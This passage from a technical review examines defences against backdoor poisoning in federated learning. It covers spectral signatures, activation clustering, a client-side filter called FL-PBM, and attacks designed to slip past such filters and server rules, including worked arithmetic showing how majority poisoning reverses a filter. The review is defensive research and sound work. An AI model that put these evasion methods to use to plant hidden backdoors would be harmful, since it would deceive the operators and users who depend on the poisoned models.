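$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

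"Separate" here means that some cut-off along $v$ puts less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group on the wrong side. The groups' averages must be further apart when there is less poison, about 7.7σ for 10% poison and about 24σ for 1%.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the researchers added 250 or 500 marked and mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. The method removed all or nearly all of them in most runs. After retraining, the attack success rate was usually within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. The method did worst in the run where the network had learned the backdoor least well, with an attack success rate of 74.2% before filtering. In that run, 57 of the 250 poisoned images survived, but these were too few to restore the backdoor after retraining. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes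 that images with subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10, are hard to separate from clean ones.

Reviewers for the NeurIPS 2018 conference asked about honest outliers, attackers who try to evade the method, and classes that naturally contain distinct groups. The published paper tests only the last of these, by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets". The method still removed every backdoored car from that class.

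### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) relied on the same difference. The method takes the output of a trained network's last hidden layer, reduces it to ten numbers per example and uses k-means to split the examples of each label into two groups. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the groups separated clean from poisoned examples with 99.97% accuracy, and merging sevens, eights and nines into one class hardly affected the result. The separation was perfect on American traffic signs with a Post-it trigger and on film reviews.

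The simplest way to look for poisoning is to suspect the smaller of the two groups, as FL-PBM does. Most clean classes split roughly in half, but some split 70 to 30, so the smaller group can be clean even when the split is uneven.

The silhouette value, which FL-PBM also uses, was only moderately informative. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned ones, and the researchers suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. FL-PBM sets its threshold at 0.9. The values are not directly comparable, because FL-PBM describes each image by two numbers instead of ten, but the large gap adds to the doubt about how often its groups can reach that threshold.

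Chen and colleagues preferred a third test, in which the defender trains a new network without the suspicious group and uses it to classify that group. Because this network was not trained on the yellow square, it should classify the marked stop signs as stop signs. The test gave the right answer in all of their experiments, but it requires extra training for every suspicious group, which would be a burden on a phone.

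### Pixels instead of representations

FL-PBM applies principal component analysis directly to images. Wehbi and colleagues cite the work on spectral signatures as a reason to expect poisoned images to stand out, but that method analyzes a network's representations of the images. When Tran and colleagues tried spectral signatures on the images directly, they found the signal too weak. When Chen and colleagues clustered raw digit images, 10% of which were poisoned, accuracy was 58.6%, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

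Their accuracy on raw images rose to 90.8% when a third of each class was poisoned. FL-PBM's tests are closer to this easier case. If 30 to 70% of one class moves to another class of the same size, poisoned images make up 23 to 41% of the enlarged class. FL-PBM's good results are therefore plausible, but they are little evidence of how well it works against attackers who use less poison. In centralised training, attacks can succeed with much less. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which adapts the 2018 method to models of program code, reports an attack success rate of 100% in every configuration, even with 1% poison. In a federation, honest updates dilute the attack, so a malicious client would probably need to poison a larger share of its data.

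A client could also examine representations, using the shared model it has just received. If that model does not yet contain the backdoor, it will not react strongly to the yellow square and may still recognise a marked stop sign as a stop sign, which would make the false label easy to spot. This seems a more promising basis for a filter than raw pixels, at least once the shared model is accurate. Wehbi and colleagues suggest pre-trained networks as a future improvement.

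### Attackers who expect a filter

The attackers in these early experiments did not try to get past a filter, but Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied attackers who did. They tested five filters, which used measures such as an example's distance from the class average, its distance from its nearest neighbours, and how badly a trained model fitted it. The filters stopped existing attacks but not three new ones.

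In the new attacks, individual poisoned examples need not look unusual. If several lie close together, a filter that removes isolated points will keep them. The attacker can also keep every example just inside a filter's limits. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error rate of a spam detector from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

These results do not apply directly to backdoors in neural networks. The models were linear, and the attacks raised the overall error rate instead of planting a hidden behaviour. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's procedure. A malicious client knows its own data and has a copy of the filter, but it cannot see other clients' data. A contractor who contaminates an honest fleet's photographs may not know which filter the fleet uses.

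*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that breaks a different assumption, that poisoned images carry a visible mark and a false label. Its poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class and are correctly labeled, and the trigger appears only when the attacker uses the finished model. The researchers made detection easier by applying the spectral method only to the poisoned class, where it flagged 135 images. The class contained 100 poisoned images, of which a random choice of 135 images would have included about 15, but the method found none for most pairs of classes and about half in the best case.

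Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that in many existing attacks the poisoned examples form a separate cluster in a network's representations, then built attacks designed to avoid this. Some triggered examples keep their correct labels, so the network has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image. The triggers also vary between examples, which scatters the poisoned examples' representations. The researchers report that these attacks got past defences based on clustering, with a high attack success rate and a negligible loss of accuracy on clean data.

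This is the most worrying of the three results for client-side sanitisation. The attack needs no control over training, so trusted hardware would not prevent it. The best counterargument is that Qi and colleagues studied a single party training on a single dataset. Correctly labelled triggered examples already weaken a backdoor, and in federated learning, averaging with honest updates would weaken it further, so the attack might need many malicious clients to succeed.

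### Why a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

Suppose forty of a fleet's photographs labelled "speed limit" contain a yellow square. An attacker may have added the squares, or a road authority may attach yellow plates to some of its speed-limit signs. If the photographs and labels are identical in both cases, a filter that uses only the dataset must treat them the same way, so it will either miss the attack or delete legitimate data.

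*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without structural information about the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. Knowledge of what a stop sign looks like, for example, can be used to spot mislabelled photographs of one. A filter that treats the smaller group of examples as suspicious instead assumes that poisoned examples are rare.

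Detection may still be possible despite this argument. Khaddaj and colleagues make their own assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and use it to derive a detector with theoretical guarantees. They report that the detector also works in practice. The assumption may be less likely to hold for a single client's data. If a fleet took nearly all its photographs of one sign on the same road, the road might be a stronger feature than the trigger.

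*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives some evidence that natural features can behave like backdoors. The researchers searched ordinary networks for patterns that worked as triggers even though nobody had planted them, then tested whether activation clustering could detect sets containing images with these patterns. The silhouette values of clean and triggered sets overlapped, and many clean sets had some of the highest values. This was a hard test for activation clustering because the networks had never trained on the triggered images, but a client that examines its data with a clean shared model would be in a similar position.

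### When poison is the majority on one client

FL-PBM and both methods from 2018 rely on poisoned examples being a minority. This is usually a reasonable assumption in centralised training, because an attacker who supplies 1% of a large dataset will rarely supply most of the examples in a class. In federated learning, a malicious client may also supply only 1% of the total data but control every example that its own filter checks.

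FL-PBM's IID tests on German traffic signs, with 150 images per class and up to 70% of a class poisoned, show how easily poisoned images can outnumber clean ones. The following arithmetic is not a reported result, and it assumes that the filter groups images by their changed labels and separates clean images from poisoned ones perfectly.

If a client relabels 70% of its stop signs as speed-limit signs, it adds 105 poisoned images to the 150 clean images with that label. The filter deletes the poisoned images because they are the smaller group. If the client also relabels 70% of its yield signs as speed-limit signs, the total rises to 210 poisoned images, which outnumber the clean ones. The filter then deletes the genuine speed-limit signs, and the model is trained on the poisoned images.

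| Share of each source class relabelled | One source class | Two source classes | Four source classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 poisoned, 150 clean | 90 poisoned, 150 clean | 180 poisoned, 150 clean |
| 50% | 75 poisoned, 150 clean | 150 poisoned, 150 clean | 300 poisoned, 150 clean |
| 70% | 105 poisoned, 150 clean | 210 poisoned, 150 clean | 420 poisoned, 150 clean |

With $k$ source classes of equal size and a share $p$ relabelled in each, poisoned images are the majority whenever $kp > 1$. In practice, the filter might split the poisoned images. For example, it could place the marked stop signs in one group and the yield signs with the genuine speed-limit signs in the other, which would remove half of the poison.

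Spectral scores reverse in the same way as the number of poisoned images grows. If clean images again lie at 0 and poisoned ones at 10, the average is 4.1 when there are 105 poisoned images. A clean image then scores 17 and a poisoned one scores 35. With 210 poisoned images, the average rises to 5.8, so a clean image scores 34 and a poisoned one scores 17.

On non-IID clients, poisoned images from a single source class can outnumber the target class's own images. Wehbi and colleagues gave these clients between 100 and 200 images per class of German signs. Relabelling 70% of a class of 200 yields 140 poisoned images, more than the 100 in the smallest possible target class. For the Belgian signs, with 30 to 60 images per class, relabelling 70% of a class of 60 yields 42 poisoned images, which outnumber a target class of 30.

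A client may also have no genuine examples of the target class. Clients in the German non-IID tests held three to six of the ten classes, so if the classes were assigned at random, 40 to 70% of clients lacked a given class. If a malicious client without speed-limit signs relabels its stop signs as "speed limit", every image under that label is poisoned. The filter then has no clean images under that label for comparison, and if it splits the poisoned images into two groups and removes the smaller, at least half of them remain.

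Attack success rates under FL-PBM still ended near zero in these tests, so such reversals were probably uncommon. The weaker attacks, which relabelled 30% of a class, would seldom have caused one. An attacker who knew the rule could cause one deliberately.

The reclassification test from 2018 could catch some of these cases, because it does not depend on group size. But the new network can recognise marked stop signs only if it has other stop signs to learn from. A client that relabelled 70% of its 150 stop signs would have 45 left, and one that relabelled all of them would have none.

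### How many examples a filter needs

Even when poison is a minority, a client may have too few examples to find the right direction $v$. Tran and colleagues give a version of their guarantee for finite datasets. It requires a poisoned share below one quarter, a wider gap between the groups and a number of examples of the order of

$$n \approx \frac{d \log n}{\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the length of the representation. With 64 numbers per image and 10% poison, this comes to about 5,500 images before constants. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, but FL-PBM's clients have at most 200. The method may work with fewer examples than the guarantee requires, but on a typical client the theory gives no assurance that it will.

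Working with pixels makes the shortage worse, because 150 images can differ from their average in at most 149 directions, however many pixels they have. Chance differences, such as several photographs taken at dusk, can then strongly affect the components the filter finds.

### Natural triggers and unrelated images

*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) describes two attacks whose triggers could occur in real photographs, unlike the small artificial patches that most filters look for. In one, the model sorted portraits by hair colour, and sunglasses made it label the hair as black. In the other, a small blue cap above a stop sign made the model classify the sign as one that governs priority.

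Two of eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. The researchers compared plain training on the altered images with their own attack, SABLE, which also changes the training objective so that the update doesn't stand out. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Server rule | Hair colour, plain training | Hair colour, SABLE | Signs, plain training | Signs, SABLE |
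|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.2 | 81.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0 | 86.5 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1 | 84.5 | 63.4 | 98.4 |
| FLAME | 59.3 | 59.8 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| FilterFL | 62.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 |

A client that must run an approved training program could not use SABLE's special objective, so the columns for plain training better show what poisoned data alone could achieve. In those columns, the attack succeeded more than half the time under every rule, though a quarter of the clients were malicious, which is a large share.

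Herath and colleagues also examined the representations of a model trained under Multi-Krum. With SABLE, many triggered portraits overlapped with genuine portraits of black-haired people, so a filter that looks for a separate cluster would probably miss many of them. With plain training, the triggered portraits were more scattered and had moved only part of the way toward the black-haired portraits.

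The researchers did not test a filter on the client, so its effect on these attacks is unknown. A filter that looks for unusual visual features would have trouble, because people in clean portraits wear sunglasses too. Counting would not help much either, because the triggered portraits could outnumber the genuine examples of black hair. Each malicious client had 300 triggered portraits, and if its 1,000 original portraits were spread evenly over the four hair colours, only 250 would show black hair. But a filter with a reliable model of hair colour could detect that a grey-haired person was wrongly labelled "black hair", even if it ignored the sunglasses.

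*On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) describes an attack in which the malicious client collects images unrelated to the task and gives them all the target label. For a traffic-sign model, these could be pictures of trees or house numbers. Any similar object can then activate the backdoor, so the attack needs no added trigger and nobody has to tamper with a sign.

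In one test, the shared model classified CIFAR-10 photographs and the attacker used handwritten digits as the unrelated images. FLAME and Multi-Krum detected most malicious updates from the plain version of this attack. A second version, which kept each malicious model close to one trained on clean data, reached an attack success rate of nearly 100% against both.

A data filter should easily separate a handwritten digit from photographs of trucks. Xu and colleagues' own server defence supports this, since it detects the malicious models by how the unrelated images shift the average and variance recorded in the network's first normalisation layer, close to the raw input. A program on the client could look for similar differences in the images directly.

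Yet deleting the smaller group could fail even here. Xu and colleagues found that replacing 30% of a client's data was often enough for the attack to work. On a client with 1,000 images spread evenly over ten classes, that would leave about 70 genuine images in the target class beside 300 unrelated ones. The filter would separate the two groups correctly, then delete the genuine images because they were fewer. It could avoid this mistake by comparing both groups with the client's other classes, or with what the shared model has learned from other clients.

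### What a false alarm costs

A filter that uses the shared model as a reference can wrongly delete rare data from honest clients. If the model was trained on few snow-covered signs, it may misclassify a correctly labelled one, and its prediction will then disagree with the label, as it would for a poisoned example. The rare examples most likely to be deleted are also the most useful for training the model.

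On a large and fairly uniform dataset, false alarms can have little effect on accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 tests with 250 poisoned images, the spectral method calls for removing 375 images from every class, including the nine classes without poison. Even if it catches all the poison, it discards 3,500 honest images out of 50,000. After retraining, accuracy on clean images was about the same as for a network trained on all the clean data.

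Average accuracy can hide a loss on a small group. Suppose that 1% of test photographs show road signs covered in snow, and that deleting such photographs from the training data lowers accuracy on them from 90% to 40%. Overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point. An operator would hardly notice this drop, even though a car using the model would misread most snow-covered signs.

Filtering can do the most harm in federations that exist to pool rare cases. If 20 hospitals each had three scans of an unusual tumour, a strict filter at each hospital would delete them as outliers. The shared model would then lose all 60 scans, which might have been enough to learn from. Only a filter with access to every hospital's data could detect that the 60 scans resemble one another.

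False alarms will also outnumber correct detections if few clients are malicious. For example, 100 fleets might each hold 1,500 photographs, with 105 poisoned images in one fleet's set. A filter that catches all 105 but wrongly flags 2% of the clean photographs will flag about 3,000 clean ones, so roughly 97% of what it deletes is harmless.

An honest client can lose fewer clean examples by checking flagged ones before deleting them. Chen and colleagues suggest showing the user a mosaic of each suspicious group, which would make it obvious if stop signs with Post-it notes were labeled "speed limit". A radiologist could review three flagged scans in a few minutes, but phone users are unlikely to review hundreds of flagged photographs. A malicious client would approve its own poisoned examples.

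## How strong real attackers are and whether the tests resemble them

Every defence described so far loses data, reduces accuracy or gives the clients extra work. Whether a defence is worthwhile depends partly on how many clients an attacker can control. Many of the tests gave the attacker between 5 and 40% of them. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that nobody could control such a share of a production federation, and that simple server defences suffice against attackers with a smaller share. Two of the four researchers worked at Google.

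### The cost of controlling clients

The strongest attacks in the literature of the time assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which had about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million Android phones. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and take over their operating systems, rent a network of already hacked phones, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade Android's malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the training program. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with this much access could make money more directly through stolen passwords, bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the server as well.

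They conclude that a realistic attacker controls at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, since model poisoning requires breaking into each device. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, including a Google workshop in 2020, rather than counts of compromised devices. The experiments discussed here are simulations, so they can show what an attacker with a given share of clients could do, but not how often anyone tries.

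A percentage is also an awkward way to state the limit, because an attacker's budget buys a certain number of devices, whatever the size of the federation. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million at $25 each. In a federation of 10,000 phones, 0.01% is one phone, and $2,500 would buy 1% of the clients at the same price. The ceilings suit the largest federations best. They also assume that the operator can prevent Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many clients.

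Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely among hospitals and banks, whatever share of members is assumed to be compromised. The members are bound by contract and professionals maintain their software, so an outsider would have to break into an institution and stay there unnoticed, or a member would have to carry out the attack and risk criminal liability.

They also argue that a realistic data poisoner prepares its examples once, before training, and never sees the shared model, because anyone who can read the model has already broken into the device and would use model poisoning, which is stronger. By this reasoning, A3FL's method of fitting poisoned data to each new model has little practical use. Guo and colleagues' exclaves could make it useful where clients' data aren't fixed, because an operator could read the model inside an exclave but not alter the training.

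### What the production experiments measured

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on all inputs. They divided handwritten characters (FEMNIST) among 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 among 1,000 and a set of shopping records among 5,000. The server selected 25 or 50 clients per round. The data poisoners trained on false labels. The model poisoners trained their copy of the model to make more errors, then scaled the update to do as much damage as the server's rule allowed.

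The paper's introduction gives these accuracies, in per cent, for plain averaging with no defence:

| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the same shares of attackers lowered accuracy by at most one point. Clipping protected the model as well as the other two rules and needed much less computation. According to the paper, plain averaging was the only rule production applications used at the time, so even clipping would have been an improvement.

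The results for plain averaging are less reassuring than the paper suggests. It describes the undefended system as highly robust, yet model poisoning lowered accuracy by ten points on FEMNIST, and elsewhere the paper calls a drop from 85% to 78–82% significant for a production service. The results section also gives different losses on FEMNIST, about two points for model poisoning and five for data poisoning. The CIFAR-10 result for 0.01% malicious clients can't describe a whole number of attackers in a federation of the usual 1,000 clients, because 0.01% of 1,000 is a tenth of a client.

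The measure of accuracy matters more, because Shejwalkar and colleagues record the highest accuracy that the model reaches in any round. Under plain averaging, their model poisoner multiplies its update by a number such as $10^{20}$, which ruins the model the first time the server selects the poisoner. On FEMNIST, with 50 clients per round, the chance that the server selects the poisoner is about 0.5% in each round and 92% at least once over the 500 rounds of training. The reported accuracy therefore mostly shows how good the model had become before the server first selected the poisoner.

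An operator could notice the collapse from such an attack and recover by returning to an earlier saved model, but a backdoor causes no such collapse to alert the operator.

The paper acknowledges in its appendix that simple false labelling can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, citing Wang and colleagues' rare-input attack, while untargeted false labelling has no effect even on an unprotected federation. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 to 1% of the clients, which is five to ten times the ceiling for data poisoning. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor in next-word prediction reached an average success rate of 50% under plain averaging with 0.01% of the clients, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. The argument about cost may well be right, but it doesn't show that attackers with very few clients can't plant backdoors.

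They also recommend limiting how many examples each client may train on, which they found to be an effective defence against untargeted data poisoning that adds little overhead. The server can't see how many examples a client holds, so the training program on the client would have to enforce the limit. This works only if the attacker can't alter the program, and client-side sanitisation depends on the same condition.

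### From a share of clients to a share of a round

An attacker's influence depends on how often the server selects its clients. If a share $p$ of a very large population is malicious and the server picks $s$ clients at random, the chance that a round contains at least one malicious client is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^s$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $s = 100$, the probability that a round includes at least one attacker is $1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$, or about one round in ten or eleven. The table compares this rate with two of the test set-ups and with a small group of hospitals.

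| Federation | Clients per round | Malicious clients per round, on average | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, 0.1% malicious | 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Phones, 0.01% malicious | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 tests by Dao and colleagues, 10% malicious | 10 of 100 | 1 | 67% |
| German non-IID tests by Wehbi and colleagues, 30% of each round malicious | 40 of 100 | 12 | 100% |
| One compromised hospital among ten | 10 | 1 | 100% |

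Norm clipping suits the phone setting better than filtering client data. When a malicious phone takes part in a round, it is almost always the only one, and if each update is clipped to norm $M$, it can move the average of 100 updates by at most $M/100$. Clipping can also work under secure aggregation, as in RoFL. A data filter would have to run on a thousand phones to reach one malicious phone, and it would delete some honest data on the other 999.

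Rare attackers can still do harm. Over 10,000 rounds, 0.1% of the clients would send about 1,000 malicious updates. Whether a backdoor can build up depends on how much it fades between attacks, which come ten or eleven rounds apart on average. In the Neurotoxin experiments, an ordinary backdoor lost half its strength in about that time, but the more durable one stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. Those experiments used ten devices per round, so a single attacker had ten times the influence it would have among the 100 clients per round assumed here.

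The 0.1% ceiling may also be too low for honest clients with poisoned data. If many phones draw on the same source, such as a popular image collection, one outsider could affect far more of them by poisoning that source than by hacking them.

FL-PBM's test is at the other extreme. Twelve of the 40 clients are malicious in each of 200 rounds, so they send 2,400 malicious updates, while the phone network with 0.1% malicious clients would send about 20 over as many rounds. Clipping is weak here because the twelve clients can together move the average by $0.3M$. Krum and FLAME still have the honest majority they need. The filter has the clearest advantage because all twelve malicious clients run it as instructed. A real federation could look like this if one careless or dishonest contractor had labelled the photographs of many honest fleets.

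The compromised hospital supplies 10% of the updates in every round, so the backdoor never has time to fade. With clipping, it can still contribute up to $M/10$ each time. The server can examine ten identified members closely, but their updates may differ for legitimate reasons, such as different scanners or patients. If the hospital's staff are honest and someone has contaminated its scans, a filter with a radiologist to review the flagged images is probably the best choice. If an intruder controls the software, the federation needs attestation or a server rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect in federations of organisations, but they used 50 members, each supplying only 2% of the updates, and again tested only untargeted attacks.

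All of this assumes that the server selects clients honestly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *DIST-FL* that whoever runs the server can bias the selection even when the selection program runs in a trusted execution environment. The operator can block messages from some clients, or restore the program to an earlier state and repeat the draw until it gives the desired result. If each draw has a 9.5% chance of including an attacker, the operator would need ten or eleven draws on average to get one that does. Their experiments used biased selection to make a model worse at recognising trucks, and did not plant a backdoor. They propose using several servers that share a tamper-resistant log and, before aggregation starts, compare which updates have arrived.

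### How researchers tested the main defences

Few of the published tests are directly comparable. In this table, an attack is "fitted to the defence" if the attacker used knowledge of that defence.

| Defences and test | Malicious share | Data and model | Trigger | Compared with | Attack fitted to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean; Shejwalkar and colleagues | 0.01 to 10% | FEMNIST with LeNet, CIFAR-10 with VGG-9, shopping records with a small network | None, untargeted | FedAvg | Yes |
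| Clipping, median, trimmed mean, Krum, FLAME; Dao and colleagues | 10%, selected at random | CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, FEMNIST with LeNet | Fixed, split and computed patterns, rare inputs | FedAvg and each other | No, the attacker doesn't know the server's rule |
| Clipping, Krum, FLAME and others, with fine-tuning; Fenaux and colleagues | 5 to 40% | CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 | Added pattern, apparently | The same rules without fine-tuning | Yes, to the server rule only |
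| FLTrust; Cao and colleagues | Up to 60% | Handwritten digits, among others | Standard backdoor | FedAvg and Krum, among others | Only in the untargeted attack |
| FL-PBM; Wehbi and colleagues | 30% of every round | German and Belgian traffic signs with LeNet-5 | Half-transparent triangle | FedAvg, LPSF, RDFL | No |
| Text filter; Chen and Li | Not stated | Five collections of short texts | Inserted letters or phrase, biblical style | No defence, and parts of the filter | No |

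The only tests covered here with attackers as rare as Shejwalkar and colleagues expect used attacks without a trigger. No test of a client filter included an attacker who knew about the filter. Neither group of tests shows how a filter performs against attackers who are rare and know about it.

Later work supports the complaint that tests make attacks look stronger than they would be in practice. Xie and colleagues had put all the attackers into the same rounds when they tested the split-trigger attack, but Dao and colleagues found it weak when the server selected malicious clients at random, which they attribute to the loss of coordination. In A3FL's published code, the poisoned images could have pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much weaker once Dao and colleagues corrected this. They also found that most attack code adds the trigger after the program has rescaled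 the image, although a real attacker would have to add it to the original picture.

Missing information makes it hard to judge how common such problems are. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used the split-trigger attack as a comparison. Four omitted the number of attacking clients, and eight omitted whether those clients joined every round or only when randomly selected. Without that second detail, a report that 10% of clients were malicious can describe very different attacks.

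Fenaux and colleagues defend testing against unrealistically strong attackers. As in cryptography, they want a defence to withstand an opponent who knows everything except what is deliberately kept secret, because it will then withstand weaker opponents too. This is a good reason to trust a defence that passes, but a poor one for rejecting a defence that fails. A defence that fails when one client in 20 is all-knowing and malicious may still stop a hacked phone that takes part once in a thousand rounds.

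### What FLAME and FLTrust would add to the FL-PBM results

Wehbi and colleagues compared FL-PBM only with plain averaging, LPSF and RDFL. They describe the last two inconsistently, so readers can't tell exactly what FL-PBM outperformed. In one passage they describe LPSF as a filter for suspicious client updates and RDFL as a rule that adjusts the clients' weights. Elsewhere they describe LPSF as a way to prune the network and RDFL as a rule that clusters and clips the clients' models.

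Like RDFL, FLAME clusters, clips and adds noise, so it might do about as well. It would be useful mainly as a common reference, because several independent groups have tested it. If FLAME failed on the traffic signs, readers could check whether it failed by removing honest clients, as it did in Dao and colleagues' tests.

Testing FLTrust would show whether a small trusted dataset on the server can replace a filter on every device. Traffic signs suit it because an operator can photograph them itself. The non-IID tests would be harder for FLTrust, because an honest client with only three of the ten classes may return an update that points in a different direction from the server's.

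The comparison should also include norm clipping, because it is the rule that needs the least computation and a filter that can't improve on it would be hard to justify.

### A fair comparison of server and client defences

A fair experiment would run four versions of the same federation: one with no defence, one with a server rule, one with a filter on the clients and one with both. The fourth would test Chen and Li's expectation that cleaner data make the server's job easier. Each version also needs a run without attackers, to measure any harm the defence itself does.

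Tests should run three kinds of attack against each version. In the first, an outsider contaminates an honest client's data without knowing the filter. In the second, a malicious operator poisons its own data but can't alter the software, so it tries its examples on a copy of the filter until they pass. In the third, the operator controls the software, skips the filter and designs its update to get past the server's rule. All three are needed because testing only the first would favour the filter, and testing only the third would favour the server's rule.

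The federations should match the three cases worked out above: many phones with rare attackers, fleets in which 30% of each round is poisoned, and ten hospitals with one compromised member. Representing an attacker share of 0.1% requires thousands of phones, because in a federation of 100 clients, like FL-PBM's, a single attacker already makes up 1%. With five repetitions, each pair of server rule and filter needs 240 runs (four versions, three federations, and three attacks plus a clean run), far fewer than the 875 that Lian and colleagues started.

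Every version should share the same clients, data and order of selection, as in their study, so that chance doesn't give any of them an advantage. This matters especially when attackers are rare. In 300 rounds with 100 phones each, an attacker who controls 0.01% of the clients would take part three times on average, and would not take part at all in one experiment out of 20.

Researchers must tune each method equally to compare them fairly. In Lian and colleagues' main runs, the split trigger trailed the complete one by up to 56.1 points on small networks because they had chosen the amount of local training to suit the complete trigger. When they tuned both over the same range of settings, the gap disappeared. A server rule with default settings could lose to a carefully tuned filter for the same reason.

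Researchers should report how many malicious updates reached the server, how many poisoned examples were used to produce them, and how much weight the updates carried in the average. Lian and colleagues call these, together with the number of attackers and trigger pixels, the attacker's budget. Researchers should also count the poisoned examples the filter caught and the clean ones it deleted, with separate figures for rare groups such as snow-covered signs. They should count the honest updates the server rule rejected, including in rounds without an attacker.

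Tests should also measure attack success for some time after the last malicious update, and compare it with how often an honestly trained model gives the target class on the same triggered images. The number of test images matters when success rates are low. Wehbi and colleagues used 200 triggered images for the Belgian signs, and even if the attack fails on all of them, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

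If clipping alone reduced attack success among the phones to the honest model's error rate, a filter there would only discard data and add running time. Among the hospitals, where staff can review flagged scans, the most useful comparison would be between the server rule with and without a filter.
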